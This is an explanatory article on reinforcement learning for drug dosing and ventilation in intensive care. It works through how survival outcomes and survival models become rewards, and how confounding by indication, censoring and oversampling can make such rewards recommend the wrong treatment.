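# Reinforcement learning for dosing and ventilation in intensive care, and whether survival-based rewards can be trusted

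## Intensive care decisions, patient records and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that searches for a good rule for making a series of decisions, where each decision affects the situation in which the next is made. Researchers have applied it to intensive care, where doctors and nurses adjust oxygen, ventilators and drugs many times a day and hospital computers log most of the adjustments. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies from 2010 to October 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing. Researchers are motivated partly by a lack of evidence from trials. According to a figure that Liu and colleagues quote, randomised trials support only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care, and many patients are too ill to enter a trial.

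Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment choice. A policy resembles a clinical protocol but can take into account more detail about the individual. To find one, a researcher must score outcomes numerically, and in intensive care the obvious outcome to score is whether the patient lived. Some studies base the score on recorded deaths, others on a statistical model that predicts death. Whether policies built or judged this way would save lives is disputed, and much of the dispute concerns details of the treatments, the records and the calculations.

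### Treatments that can harm in both directions

Oxygen flow in litres per minute is a poor measure of dose unless the device and the inspired oxygen fraction are also known. This fraction is the share of oxygen in the gas a patient breathes in, and it is 21% in room air. A nasal cannula (two short prongs in the nostrils) delivers 1 to 6 litres a minute, and each litre adds about four percentage points to the fraction, so three litres give about 33%. A simple face mask gives 40 to 60% and needs at least 5 litres a minute, because at lower flows the patient may rebreathe carbon dioxide. *Practice of oxygen administration in patients hospitalized in internal medicine wards* (Bozkurt Esengul, Topeli and Halacli, 2025) used these rules of thumb in a survey of one Turkish hospital, but noted that the true fraction varies with the patient's breathing. High-flow nasal devices deliver up to 60 litres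 a minute of warm, moist gas, and the clinician sets flow and oxygen fraction separately, as *High-Flow Nasal Cannula in Adult Acute Care* (Orso, Meroi and colleagues, 2026) explains. Forty litres a minute can therefore carry 30% oxygen or 90%.

Too little oxygen starves the tissues, and low blood oxygen is associated with higher mortality. Too much can damage cells through oxidative stress and make air sacs collapse, according to the 2026 review *Oxygen physiology and mechanisms of oxygen toxicity*. The British Thoracic Society recommends a blood oxygen saturation of 94–98% for most adults and 88–92% for patients at risk of retaining carbon dioxide, such as those with chronic obstructive lung disease. Patients are not always kept within these ranges. In the Turkish survey, 8 of 13 patients with a flare-up of that disease were above theirs. The best target may also differ between patients.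 The 2026 review cites evidence that lower saturation targets reduce deaths in acute brain injury, while higher targets reduce deaths in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A learned policy is supposed to pick up such differences.

A ventilator pushes gas into the lungs, usually through a tube in the windpipe. Clinicians set the oxygen fraction, the tidal volume (the size of each breath) and the positive end-expiratory pressure, or PEEP (the pressure left in the lungs at the end of a breath out). Large breaths overstretch the air sacs, and breaths that are too small let carbon dioxide build up and oxygen fall. The usual protective setting is 6 millilitres per kilogram of predicted body weight, though Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ventilator-induced lung injury*, stress that it does not suit every patient. Too little PEEP lets air sacs collapse and reopen at every breath,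 which injures them through shearing, and too much keeps them overstretched. In a classic experiment that Li and colleagues describe, rats ventilated at high pressure with no PEEP developed fluid in the lungs, while rats at the same peak pressure with 10 centimetres of water of PEEP did not. A clinician who cuts the tidal volume often raises the breathing rate and the PEEP to compensate, which can deliver more energy to the lungs and undo the benefit.

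Sedatives and painkillers keep patients comfortable and help them tolerate the breathing tube. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) point out in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* that untreated pain disturbs the heart and breathing and can cause lasting harm, but that the drugs can also be life-threatening. Patients may pull out their tubes if sedation is light, or stay on the ventilator longer if it is heavy. *The impact of sedation depth on the occurrence of delirium and prognosis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 11 studies with 3,466 patients, found that the odds of death were 1.71 times as high under deep sedation. It does not conclude that deep sedation caused the deaths, because severe illness could explain both.

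Vasopressors, such as noradrenaline, raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too low a dose leaves the kidneys and brain short of blood, while too high a dose can severely reduce blood flow to the gut, fingers and toes, and can disturb the heart's rhythm. As with the other treatments, the best dose lies between these extremes and changes with the patient's condition.

### What the records hold and what they lack

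Much of this research uses MIMIC, a family of databases from a hospital in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a release with 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 patients between 2008 and 2022. The release contains vital signs, laboratory results, urine output, ventilator settings, billing diagnoses, and drug infusions with their rates and start and end times. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) lists other databases: eICU, with 200,859 stays across 208 American hospitals; AmsterdamUMCdb, with 23,106 admissions to one Dutch centre; and HiRID, from Bern in Switzerland, with almost 34,000 admissions and a data entry every two minutes.

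Whether a patient counts as a survivor depends on when survival is measured. In an earlier MIMIC-IV release of 73,181 intensive care stays, 11.6% ended with a death in hospital, but one-year mortality was 38.6%. Measuring survival at one year instead of at discharge would therefore change the outcome for more than a quarter of the stays. Deaths after discharge come from the Massachusetts state registry, which the database team matched to patients by name, birth date and social security number, so a death registered in another state could be mistaken for survival.

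Researchers first divide each stay into equal time steps. In the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, a step could last ten minutes for deciding when to take patients off the ventilator, an hour for blood sugar targets, or a day for combinations of drugs. Romero-Hernández and Camara turned 47,144 stays into hourly rows. They deleted implausible values, carried the last measurement forward for as long as clinical limits allowed, and filled the remaining gaps with statistical estimates, so the learning program receives a partly reconstructed patient record. They also converted fentanyl and hydromorphone into morphine equivalents so that one number could represent all opioids.

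Coarse time steps also hide the order of events. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops at 10:05, a nurse raises the vasopressor dose at 10:10, and the pressure recovers by 10:30. The row for that hour then shows a normal-looking average pressure alongside a high dose.

The most serious omission from the records is the clinician's reasons for each decision. The free text released with MIMIC-IV consists of radiology reports and discharge summaries, which doctors write about the whole stay, and the order system keeps little beyond each order's time and type. A nurse may raise a sedative's infusion rate because the patient is grabbing at the tube or because a painful procedure is due in ten minutes, but the database shows the same higher rate either way. When clinicians give a treatment because the patient looked worse, and the records omit that reason, the treatment itself will look harmful,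 which is called confounding by indication.

### The terms of reinforcement learning on one patient

Take an invented patient with pneumonia who breathes through a nasal cannula, and whose record a researcher has cut into four-hour steps.

| Step | State (saturation, breaths per minute) | Action (oxygen flow) | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88%, 30 | 2 L/min | 0 | 0.81 |
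| 2 | 91%, 26 | 4 L/min | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 95%, 20 | 3 L/min | +1 (leaves alive) | 1.00 |

The state is her recorded condition at one step, the action is the treatment she gets at that step, and the reward is the number that scores the result. The researcher has chosen a reward of 0 until the end of the stay, then +1 if she survives or −1 if she dies. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ, here 0.9, once for each step after the current one. The return from step 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

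The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of each time step. Romero-Hernández and Camara used 0.99 with hourly steps, so in the first hour of a ten-day stay, a penalty for death at the end is weighted at about 9% of its full value. With four-hour steps, the same factor would give a weight of about 55%.

A return belongs to one patient and one course of events. A Q-value is an expectation: the return to expect, on average, if a patient in a given state gets a given action now and the policy makes every choice afterwards. Q-values at neighbouring steps obey the Bellman equation, which Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) set out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. For a policy π that names one action per state, it reads:

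Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

In words, the value of giving treatment a in state s is the immediate reward r plus the discounted average value of the next state s′, where the policy chooses the treatment. Suppose three quarters of patients in the step 2 condition who get 4 litres move to a condition worth 0.8, and one quarter move to a condition worth −0.4. The average is 0.5 and the immediate reward is 0, so the Q-value of 4 litres is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If 2 litres would send half of the same patients to each condition, its Q-value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A policy that takes the higher Q-value gives 4 litres. To find the best possible policy, the program replaces the policy's choice at s′ with the action that has the highest Q-value there.

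This assumes that the state contains all the past information relevant to the future. Of two patients with a saturation of 91%, one may be improving and the other getting worse, so some researchers build the state from the whole history of measurements and treatments. Romero-Hernández and Camara did this with a neural network that keeps a running memory, though no such memory can recover information the staff never recorded.

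### Learning from a fixed set of records

A program can learn Go by playing millions of games and losing most of them, but nobody can let it experiment with doses on critically ill patients that way. It therefore learns offline, from a fixed set of records of what clinicians did. One common method, fitted Q-iteration, starts with rough guesses for all Q-values. For every recorded step, it adds the observed reward to the discounted value of the highest guess for the next state. It then fits a statistical model to these sums and repeats the process with the improved guesses.

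Choosing the action with the highest estimated value can favour actions that were rarely tried. Suppose seven in ten patients with a condition survive at any oxygen flow. A thousand patients got 4 litres, so the survival estimate for that flow is sound. Only three got 10 litres. The chance that all three survived is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, and if they did, 10 litres has a perfect record. A method that always takes the highest value will then choose 10 litres, and the Bellman equation carries the inflated value back into every earlier state that leads there. The estimate for a dose that no one ever gave is pure extrapolation. A program that could try the dose would soon correct its estimate. Riachi and colleagues cite a demonstration that offline methods overrate unseen actions even when the records come from an optimal policy.

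Gaps in the records can also mislead in the opposite direction. Riachi and colleagues describe a study of sepsis in which the learned policy advised less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively, and the reward function gave those stays low scores because organ failure was severe. The records included no comparable untreated patients, so the program could not learn that withholding treatment might be worse.

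The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to what clinicians did. Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two separate estimators of the Q-value, used the lower estimate, and penalised the policy for departing from the recorded doses. A policy constrained this way can improve on ordinary practice only where practice already varied.

### Survival analysis

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event such as death. In this research, a survival model can provide the reward used to train a policy, or it can be used to estimate how many patients the trained policy would save.

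The basic quantity in survival analysis is the hazard, the probability that a patient who has survived so far dies in the next time step. A patient must survive every step in turn, so the overall survival probability is the product of (1 − hazard) over the steps. With daily hazards of 2%, 5% and 1%, the probability of surviving all three days is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 92%.

For some patients the date of death is unknown because observation stopped while they were alive, which is called censoring. In MIMIC-IV, all surviving patients are censored one year after their last discharge. Censored patients still provide information because they count among those at risk until observation stops. Standard methods assume that they face the same risk as similar patients who remain under observation. If observation ends at discharge from intensive care, this assumption fails badly because the patients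 who leave alive are the ones who have recovered.

The Cox model, the most widely used survival model in medicine, links the hazard to a patient's characteristics:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that all patients share, the x's are predictors such as age or oxygen flow, and each β is a weight that the computer estimates from the records. Cox's hazard is a rate at an instant, but over short steps it behaves much like the probability above. Each unit increase in a predictor multiplies the hazard by a constant factor. If ten years of age multiply it by 1.5, then twenty years multiply it by 2.25, and these factors are the same on the first day and the twentieth. This is a problem for dosing, because with a single linear term for oxygen flow, the predicted hazard can only rise or only fall as the flow increases. The model can show harm at both ends of the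 range only if the analyst adds a curved term.

Researchers commonly grade survival models by the concordance index. Among pairs of patients in which it is clear who died first, the index is the share in which the model gave that patient the higher risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The index depends only on the order of the risks, so a model that doubled every patient's risk would score the same. It also doesn't measure whether a model predicts treatment effects correctly. Patients on 10 litres of oxygen per minute die more often than patients on 2 because they are sicker, so a model that associates high flow with a higher risk of death will rank patients well. The model would also wrongly predict that turning the oxygen down lowers the risk of death, but this error would not reduce its concordance index.

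### Ventilator-free days

Many ventilation trials measure ventilator-free days, an outcome that combines survival with time on the ventilator. It counts the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator within a set period, usually 28 days, and a patient who dies within that period scores zero. Serpa, Bailey and colleagues (2024) warn in *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* that this measure can make a large benefit look trivial. In their example, a survivor who needed the ventilator for three days scores 25 and one who needed it for two scores 26, so a one-third cut in ventilation time raises the score by only 4%.

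A more basic complaint is that death scores the same as 28 days on a ventilator, which few patients would regard as equal. The measure also combines deaths with time on the ventilator, and a treatment can change one without much changing the other. In the ARMA trial, which compared small with large tidal volumes, 24% of patients on small volumes had died by day 28, against 34% on large ones, but survivors in the two groups spent a similar time on the ventilator, averaging 8.9 and 8.6 days (Bruhn, Kattan and Cavalcanti, 2024, *Challenges and limitations of using ventilator-free days as an outcome*).

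## How deaths and survival models become rewards

A reinforcement learning program needs a reward at every time step, even if most of the rewards are zero, whereas a trial can count ventilator-free days once, on day 28. Researchers have derived rewards from survival by rewarding the recorded outcome, rewarding each fall in a predicted risk of death, or putting a predicted hazard into the Bellman equation. Some keep the survival model out of training and use it only to estimate how many patients would die under the finished policy.

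### Rewards for recorded deaths

The simplest scheme is a terminal reward, given once at the end of the stay:

r = +R if the patient survives, −R if the patient dies, and 0 at every earlier step

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, set R at 15 for a policy that chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, set it at 100 for VentAI, a policy for ventilator settings. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* also used 100, for the daily choice of whether to give a diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys remove fluid. This reward is attractive because it needs no model of risk and records what happened to the patient. It remains a standard point of comparison.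 *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, compares it with a reward learned from clinical notes.

The choice between 15 and 100 makes no difference in principle, because multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the order of the Q-values unchanged. Without discounting, a patient whose probability of surviving is p has an expected return of:

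R × p − R × (1 − p) = R × (2p − 1)

In Raghu and colleagues' test data, 13.7% of patients died in hospital, so the average return would be 15 × (0.863 − 0.137), or about 10.9. If R were 100, it would be 72.6.

The period over which deaths are counted matters more. Raghu and colleagues counted deaths in hospital, because too many unrecorded events can affect survival over three months. Peine and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days, and Romero-Hernández and Camara followed patients for 30 days after discharge. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, count deaths only until discharge from intensive care. They argue that if a patient dies 60 days later, the penalty may teach the program that stabilising and discharging her was a mistake. But Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, points out that sepsis survivors often return to hospital and have shorter lives,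 so two patients who leave alive may be in very different health. An early cut-off ties the reward more closely to the treatment, but gives the full reward for a patient who goes home and dies a week later.

Terminal rewards give a program little to learn from. Nanayakkara's sepsis data contain 2,596,604 hourly transitions from 18,472 patients, or one outcome per 141 transitions and one death per 1,420. Suppose a patient dies after 18 decisions, one of which was a mistake. All 18 lead to the same −R, and the program can identify the mistake only by comparing this patient with many similar patients who got a different dose at one of those steps. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

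The calculation is also slow. If fitted Q-iteration starts with all values at zero, the first round changes only the values of final steps, the second round reaches the steps before those, and so on. For a three-day stay divided into four-hour steps, it takes 18 rounds for the outcome to affect the value of the first decision, and every round adds some estimation error. Raghu and colleagues sped up training by sampling transitions more often if their network's last error on them had been large.

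Many designers add small rewards before the final outcome. *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* gives +50 for survival and −50 for death at 28 days, plus 0.3 for each one-point fall in the SOFA score. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, so a fall from the worst possible score to the best would earn only 7.2. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives +1 for survival and −1 for death at 90 days, and adds rewards for improvement in a severity score and in driving pressure, the pressure that inflates the lungs at each breath.

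*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* also starts from ±1. At each step, it adds up to 0.10 for a falling SOFA score, with 0.05 for a two-point fall, and up to 0.05 for falling blood sugar. The caps are meant to stop these terms from outweighing death. But because they apply to each step separately, the total reward can rise even when the SOFA score ends where it started. A sudden rise of eight points subtracts 0.10, while two later falls of four points add 0.10 each, for a net gain of 0.10 before discounting.

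Xu and colleagues object that designers choose such weights ad hoc and often make the terminal reward so large that the other rewards have little effect. The weights are hard to set because small step rewards give the program little more information than the terminal reward alone, and large ones can outweigh the penalty for a death.

### Rewards for a fall in predicted risk

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a signal at every step that still concerned death. They trained a neural network to predict, from a patient's current measurements alone, the probability f that the patient would die. Their reward is the fall in the log-odds of death over one four-hour step:

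r = log[ f(o) / (1 − f(o)) ] − log[ f(o′) / (1 − f(o′)) ]

Here o stands for the current measurements and o′ for the next ones. The odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. At a risk of 20%, the odds are 0.25 and their natural logarithm is −1.39. At 15%, the odds are 0.18 and the logarithm is −1.73. A fall from 20% to 15% therefore gives a reward of about 0.35, and a rise from 15% to 20% gives about −0.35. Peng and colleagues preferred log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied little. Across more than 186,000 transitions, the rewards lay between −3 and 3. A reward of 3 means the predicted odds of death fell to about a twentieth of their previous value in four hours.

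The formula printed in the paper instead multiplies the log-odds at the next step by an extra f(o′). The same factor appears in the copy that Peng and colleagues keep on a Harvard website and in the survey by Riachi and colleagues. With that factor, an improvement from 20% to 15% and a deterioration from 20% to 30% would both earn −1.13. The factor is probably a misprint, because no one could train a sensible policy on that reward and it contradicts the definition that Peng and colleagues give in words.

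Peng and colleagues' predictor reached an accuracy of 73.1%, which is hard to interpret because they do not state whether they balanced the test data. They trained the network on equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, but only 12% of the patients died. Predicting survival for every patient would therefore be right 88% of the time on unbalanced test data and 50% of the time on balanced data.

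Balanced training also exaggerates risk. With these proportions, it multiplies the predicted odds of death roughly sevenfold. In a well-fitted model, this adds the same constant to the log-odds before and after each step, so the subtraction removes it. The log-odds reward is therefore fairly robust to this distortion, which can cause serious problems in other designs.

A more basic problem is that the reward does not depend on whether the patient actually survives. If a patient's last predicted risk is 15%, her stay receives the same reward whether she goes home or dies. Peng and colleagues accepted this partly because they could not reliably estimate how a new policy would affect actual deaths. They estimated an average return of 3.76 for the clinicians and 5.72 for their best policy, but these returns are discounted sums of changes in log-odds and cannot be converted into a number of lives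 saved. Riachi and colleagues add that the network predicts mortality under the care clinicians gave, so the same measurements might carry a different risk under a new policy. They also note that the reward lacks the mathematical form known to leave the best policy unchanged.

*Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* uses the level of the log-odds of dying instead of the change, and adds it up over the stay as a cost to minimise. The total depends heavily on the length of the stay. At a steady risk of 15%, each step contributes −1.73, so ten steps give a lower total than five and are scored as better. The paper describes the total as a measure of the odds of dying over the whole period, but adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the odds at each step, which doesn't give the odds for the whole period.

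Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, kept the recorded outcome and added predicted risk to it. They fitted XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to estimate each patient's probability p of dying, and called the result a mortality index. Discharge earns +1 and death −1. Every other step earns the fall in the index:

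r = p(now) − p(four hours later)

The choice between probabilities and log-odds changes which patients count most. If the reward is the drop in the predicted probability of death, a fall from 20% to 15% earns 0.05 and a fall from 2% to 1% earns 0.01. If the reward is the drop in log-odds, the same falls earn 0.35 and 0.70. The log-odds reward is therefore twice as large for the second fall, even though the first prevents five times as many deaths per hundred patients if the predictions are right.

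The index had an area under the curve of 0.85, meaning that in 85% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died. At the threshold that Liu, Greenstein and colleagues examined, it flagged 73.1% of the patients who died, but only a third of the patients it flagged died. The most important predictor was the Glasgow coma scale, which measures consciousness. That is reasonable for fluids and vasopressors, but a similar index would make a poor reward for sedation, because sedatives lower consciousness by design and their intended effect would be scored as a rising risk of death.

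Adding the index changed the recommendations moderately. With the terminal reward alone, the method rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' actions as worse than its own choice, compared with 64.0% with the index. The average recommended fluid volume fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues suggest that the closer agreement may mean the new reward resembles what clinicians are trying to achieve. This is plausible, but it is not evidence that patients would do better.

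They also found a bias that would remain whichever of these rewards was used. Mildly ill patients had received less treatment and survived more often than severely ill patients, so when the program grouped both into one state, the learned policy favoured less treatment for everyone in it. They reduced the problem by grouping patients on combinations of measurements that closely tracked outcomes and treatments, though some mixing of mild and severe cases remained.

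Later work has moved towards computer-designed scores. Nanayakkara cites an earlier project of his that used a neural network to learn a risk score and rewarded each fall in that score. Xu and colleagues had a large language model write candidate reward functions in code. Each candidate scores how close the patient's measurements are to healthy values, gives less weight to old measurements, rewards improvement and penalises treatment. The researchers then ranked the candidates, partly by how well each stay's total reward correlated with survival and stable organ function. They left survival out of the reward itself because they think rewarding survival alone would encourage aggressive treatment that leaves patients in poor condition.

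### The hazard as a discount factor

A survival model can also recommend treatments without rewards. *DeepSurv* (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2018) replaces the weighted sum inside the Cox model with a neural network, so that the hazard is h₀(t) × exp(g(x)). It gives each treatment its own function g and recommends the treatment with the lowest value. If g is 0.4 under treatment A and 0.1 under treatment B, the patient's hazard is exp(0.3), or 1.35, times as high under A as under B, so the method recommends B. An ordinary Cox model gives the same difference between treatments for every patient, and so the same advice, unless the analyst adds terms that let the treatment's effect vary with patient characteristics. DeepSurv handles a single decision based on measurements at the start, but patients in intensive care need a new decision every few hours.

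Nanayakkara extended the idea to sequences of decisions. He found ordinary rewards arbitrary and ordinary Q-values hard to interpret, especially with discounting, and wanted a value that a doctor could read as a probability of leaving intensive care alive. Let h(s, a) be the hazard for a patient in state s who gets treatment a. The probability of surviving the whole stay is the average, over the possible courses of the illness, of:

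(1 − h(s₀, a₀)) × (1 − h(s₁, a₁)) × (1 − h(s₂, a₂)) × …

The first factor depends only on the present state and treatment, so it can stand outside the average. The remaining factors are the survival probability from the next state onwards. This gives the survival Q-function:

Q(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) · E[ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

The value is 1 when the patient leaves alive and 0 when the patient dies. Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, this one has no immediate reward, and it uses the survival probability 1 − h, where h is the hazard, in place of the discount factor γ. Suppose a low vasopressor dose carries a hazard of 2% and leads to states with an average value of 0.90, while a high dose carries a hazard of 3% and leads to states with an average value of 0.93. The low dose has a value of 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882 and the high dose 0.97 × 0.93 = 0.902, so the policy chooses the high dose despite its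 greater immediate risk. Nanayakkara proved that repeated updates converge to a single solution as long as the hazard never drops below some positive minimum, because every update then shrinks the errors, as it would with a discount factor.

The equation gives a true survival probability only if the average is limited to patients still alive at the next step. Nanayakkara's training procedure also sets the recorded final states of dying patients to 0. If those zeros enter the average, each death counts twice, once through the hazard and once through the zero. If true survival were 90%, the calculated value would be closer to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

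Nanayakkara tested the method on the 18,472 sepsis patients, 1,828 of whom died, using nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. For comparison, he trained the same type of network on a terminal reward of ±1 and rescaled both sets of values from 0 to 1. In the last 24 hours before death, the terminal-reward network still gave patients a median value above 0.75, as if most of them were doing well. The survival Q-function separated dying patients from survivors much more clearly.

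The comparison favours the new method for reasons unrelated to its equation. Deaths made up only 0.07% of the hourly states, so Nanayakkara trained the hazard network on extra samples from patients who died, half of them from the final state. He did not do this for the terminal-reward network, and he acknowledges that a more balanced sample might have made that network's values more realistic. He also excluded patients who left intensive care but died later in the hospital, so every discharge in the data looks like a success.

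Oversampling deaths also makes the network overestimate the hazard. The true hazard averages 0.07% per hour, and the average stay in the data lasted about 140 hours. Survival is then 0.9993 to the power of 140, or about 91%, close to the 90% who actually survived. If the network's hazard is ten times too high, survival becomes 0.993 to the power of 140, or about 37%. This is usually corrected by dividing the predicted odds of death by the factor that oversampling introduced, but Nanayakkara does not report doing so. Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 would also hide an error in their overall level.

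An inflated hazard can also change the choice of treatment. Suppose treatment A gives every patient a 90% chance of survival, while treatment B gives half of them 98% and the other half 78%. Treatment A is better, because B's average is 88%. Multiplying small hazards by ten is roughly the same as raising each survival probability to the tenth power. That gives 35% for A, and 82% and 8% for the two halves under B, an average of 45%, so B now looks better even though more patients would die under it.

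In Nanayakkara's experiment, the survival-based policy recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors in 60% of states, while clinicians gave neither in 28%. Confounding by indication could produce this pattern. Nanayakkara calls the results preliminary and does not claim that his policy is better than the clinicians'.

Other researchers try to maximise survival time itself. *Counterfactual Survival Q-learning via Buckley-James Boosting* (2025) predicts the logarithm of survival time under each treatment, using data from outside intensive care. Its main difficulty is censoring. Nanayakkara could largely ignore this problem because hospital records show how each stay in intensive care ended.

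### A survival model that only judges

A researcher may train a policy on any reward and bring in a survival model afterwards, to estimate how many patients would die if doctors followed the policy. In its basic form the estimate is an average over simulated or recorded patients:

estimated mortality = average of [ 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T) ]

Each h is the predicted hazard at one step under the treatment that the policy picks. In the earlier example, with daily hazards of 2%, 5% and 1%, the predicted risk of death is about 8%. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) makes such an estimate with simulated patients, using a model learned from the records to predict how each patient's condition changes under the policy's treatments. This approach is appealing because it gives a result in deaths, which a doctor can compare with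 current practice.

Raghu and colleagues used recorded deaths to evaluate their policy in a simpler way. They sorted the Q-values of the clinicians' actions into bins, calculated the share of patients in each bin who died, and used the resulting curve to convert their policy's estimated return into a death rate. The result suggested that the policy could lower mortality by up to 3.6 percentage points from the observed 13.7%. They also used the curve to estimate mortality under the clinicians, and took the result, 13.9%, as a sign of good calibration. But they had drawn the curve from the same test patients and clinicians' treatments, so a close match was almost certain and is little evidence about treatments that the clinicians did not give.

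An evaluation provides a check on a policy only if its errors differ from those of the training reward. If a survival model wrongly attributes deaths to high oxygen flow, using it as the reward would push the policy towards low flows, and using it again to evaluate the policy would make those low flows appear to save lives. A second model fitted to the same records is likely to have the same error.

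| Construction | Formula | Worked number | Designers' reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward (training) | +R for survival, −R for death, otherwise 0 | With R = 15 and 13.7% mortality, an average return of 10.9 | Uses the recorded outcome and needs no risk model | Raghu and colleagues |
| Fall in predicted risk (training) | Log-odds or probability of death now, minus the same at the next step | A fall from 20% to 15% earns 0.35 as log-odds or 0.05 as a probability | Gives a signal at every step | Peng and colleagues; Liu, Greenstein and colleagues |
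| Hazard as discount (training) | Q = (1 − h) × average Q of the next state | A hazard of 2% and a next value of 0.90 give 0.882 | Makes Q-values readable as survival probabilities | Nanayakkara |
| Survival model as judge (after training) | Average of 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T) | Hazards of 2%, 5% and 1% give 8% mortality | Expresses a policy's effect in deaths | *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* |

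## When a survival-based reward points to the wrong treatment

A survival model can wrongly attribute deaths to high oxygen flow even when every entry in the records is correct. Other errors come from the form of the model or the way rewards add up, and better records would not fix them. Some of these errors affect training, some affect the evaluation of a finished policy, and several affect both.

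### Sicker patients get more treatment

Suppose a hospital treated 1,000 patients with either low or high oxygen flow. Half were mildly ill and half severely ill, and the doctors gave high flow mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Low flow | High flow |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (500) | 400 treated, 8 died (2%) | 100 treated, 1 died (1%) |
| Severe (500) | 100 treated, 40 died (40%) | 400 treated, 120 died (30%) |
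| All (1,000) | 500 treated, 48 died (9.6%) | 500 treated, 121 died (24.2%) |

High flow lowers the risk of death in both mildly and severely ill patients. An analyst whose records don't include severity sees only the bottom row, where patients on high flow die two and a half times as often as those on low flow. They die more often because four in five of them are severely ill, compared with one in five of those on low flow.

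A policy trained on the bottom row, with a terminal reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, would give everyone low flow, because the average return is 1 − 2 × 0.096 = 0.81 for low flow and 1 − 2 × 0.242 = 0.52 for high flow. A survival model fitted to the same records and used to evaluate the policy would predict a fall in mortality from the observed 16.9% to 9.6%. In fact, 2% of the mild patients and 40% of the severe ones would die, which makes 210 deaths, or 21%. The model would predict 73 fewer deaths per thousand patients than observed, when there would actually be 41 more. Giving everyone high flow would have cut mortality to 15.5%. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

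The same pattern appears in models that doctors use. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses PREDICT, a New Zealand model of heart disease risk based on more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model estimates a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for the tablets lowers the estimate to 8%. Doctors probably prescribed the tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, so the lower estimate is not a reason for her to stop taking them.

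Peng and colleagues suspected a similar bias in one of their sepsis policies, which copied the treatments of survivors among the 300 most similar recorded cases. It recommended giving no treatment about twice as often as clinicians did, perhaps because the survivors had been healthier to begin with. In the invented hospital, 452 of the 831 survivors had low flow, so copying survivors would also reduce treatment. But the direction of the error does not depend on confounding alone, since a neural network they trained on the same patients recommended the highest dose of both fluids and vasopressors 3.8 times as often as clinicians did.

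The obvious remedy is to record severity. A model that includes it compares 2% with 1% and 40% with 30%, and chooses high flow both times. Schrod, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *BITES*, a method for choosing treatments from survival data, set out two conditions for such comparisons to show the effect of treatment:

- Unconfoundedness: among patients with the same recorded condition, the doctors' choice has no connection with how the patients would fare under each treatment. The records must therefore contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.
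- Overlap: every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment. If no severely ill patient had received low flow, the 40% would be missing from the table, and a model would have to extrapolate it from the mildly ill.

In intensive care both conditions must hold at every time step, and a rough record of severity may not be enough. Suppose the hospital has a severity label that is right for 80% of patients in each group, whatever their treatment. Among patients labelled severe, 21% die on low flow and 28% on high flow. Among those labelled mild, 4% die on low flow and 16% on high flow. The model still recommends low flow for everyone. If the label is right for 95% of patients, the comparison among those labelled severe correctly favours high flow, with 33% dying on low flow and 30% on high flow. The comparison among those labelled mild still wrongly favours low flow, at 2.5% against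 6%, because a few mislabelled severe patients account for most of the deaths on high flow.

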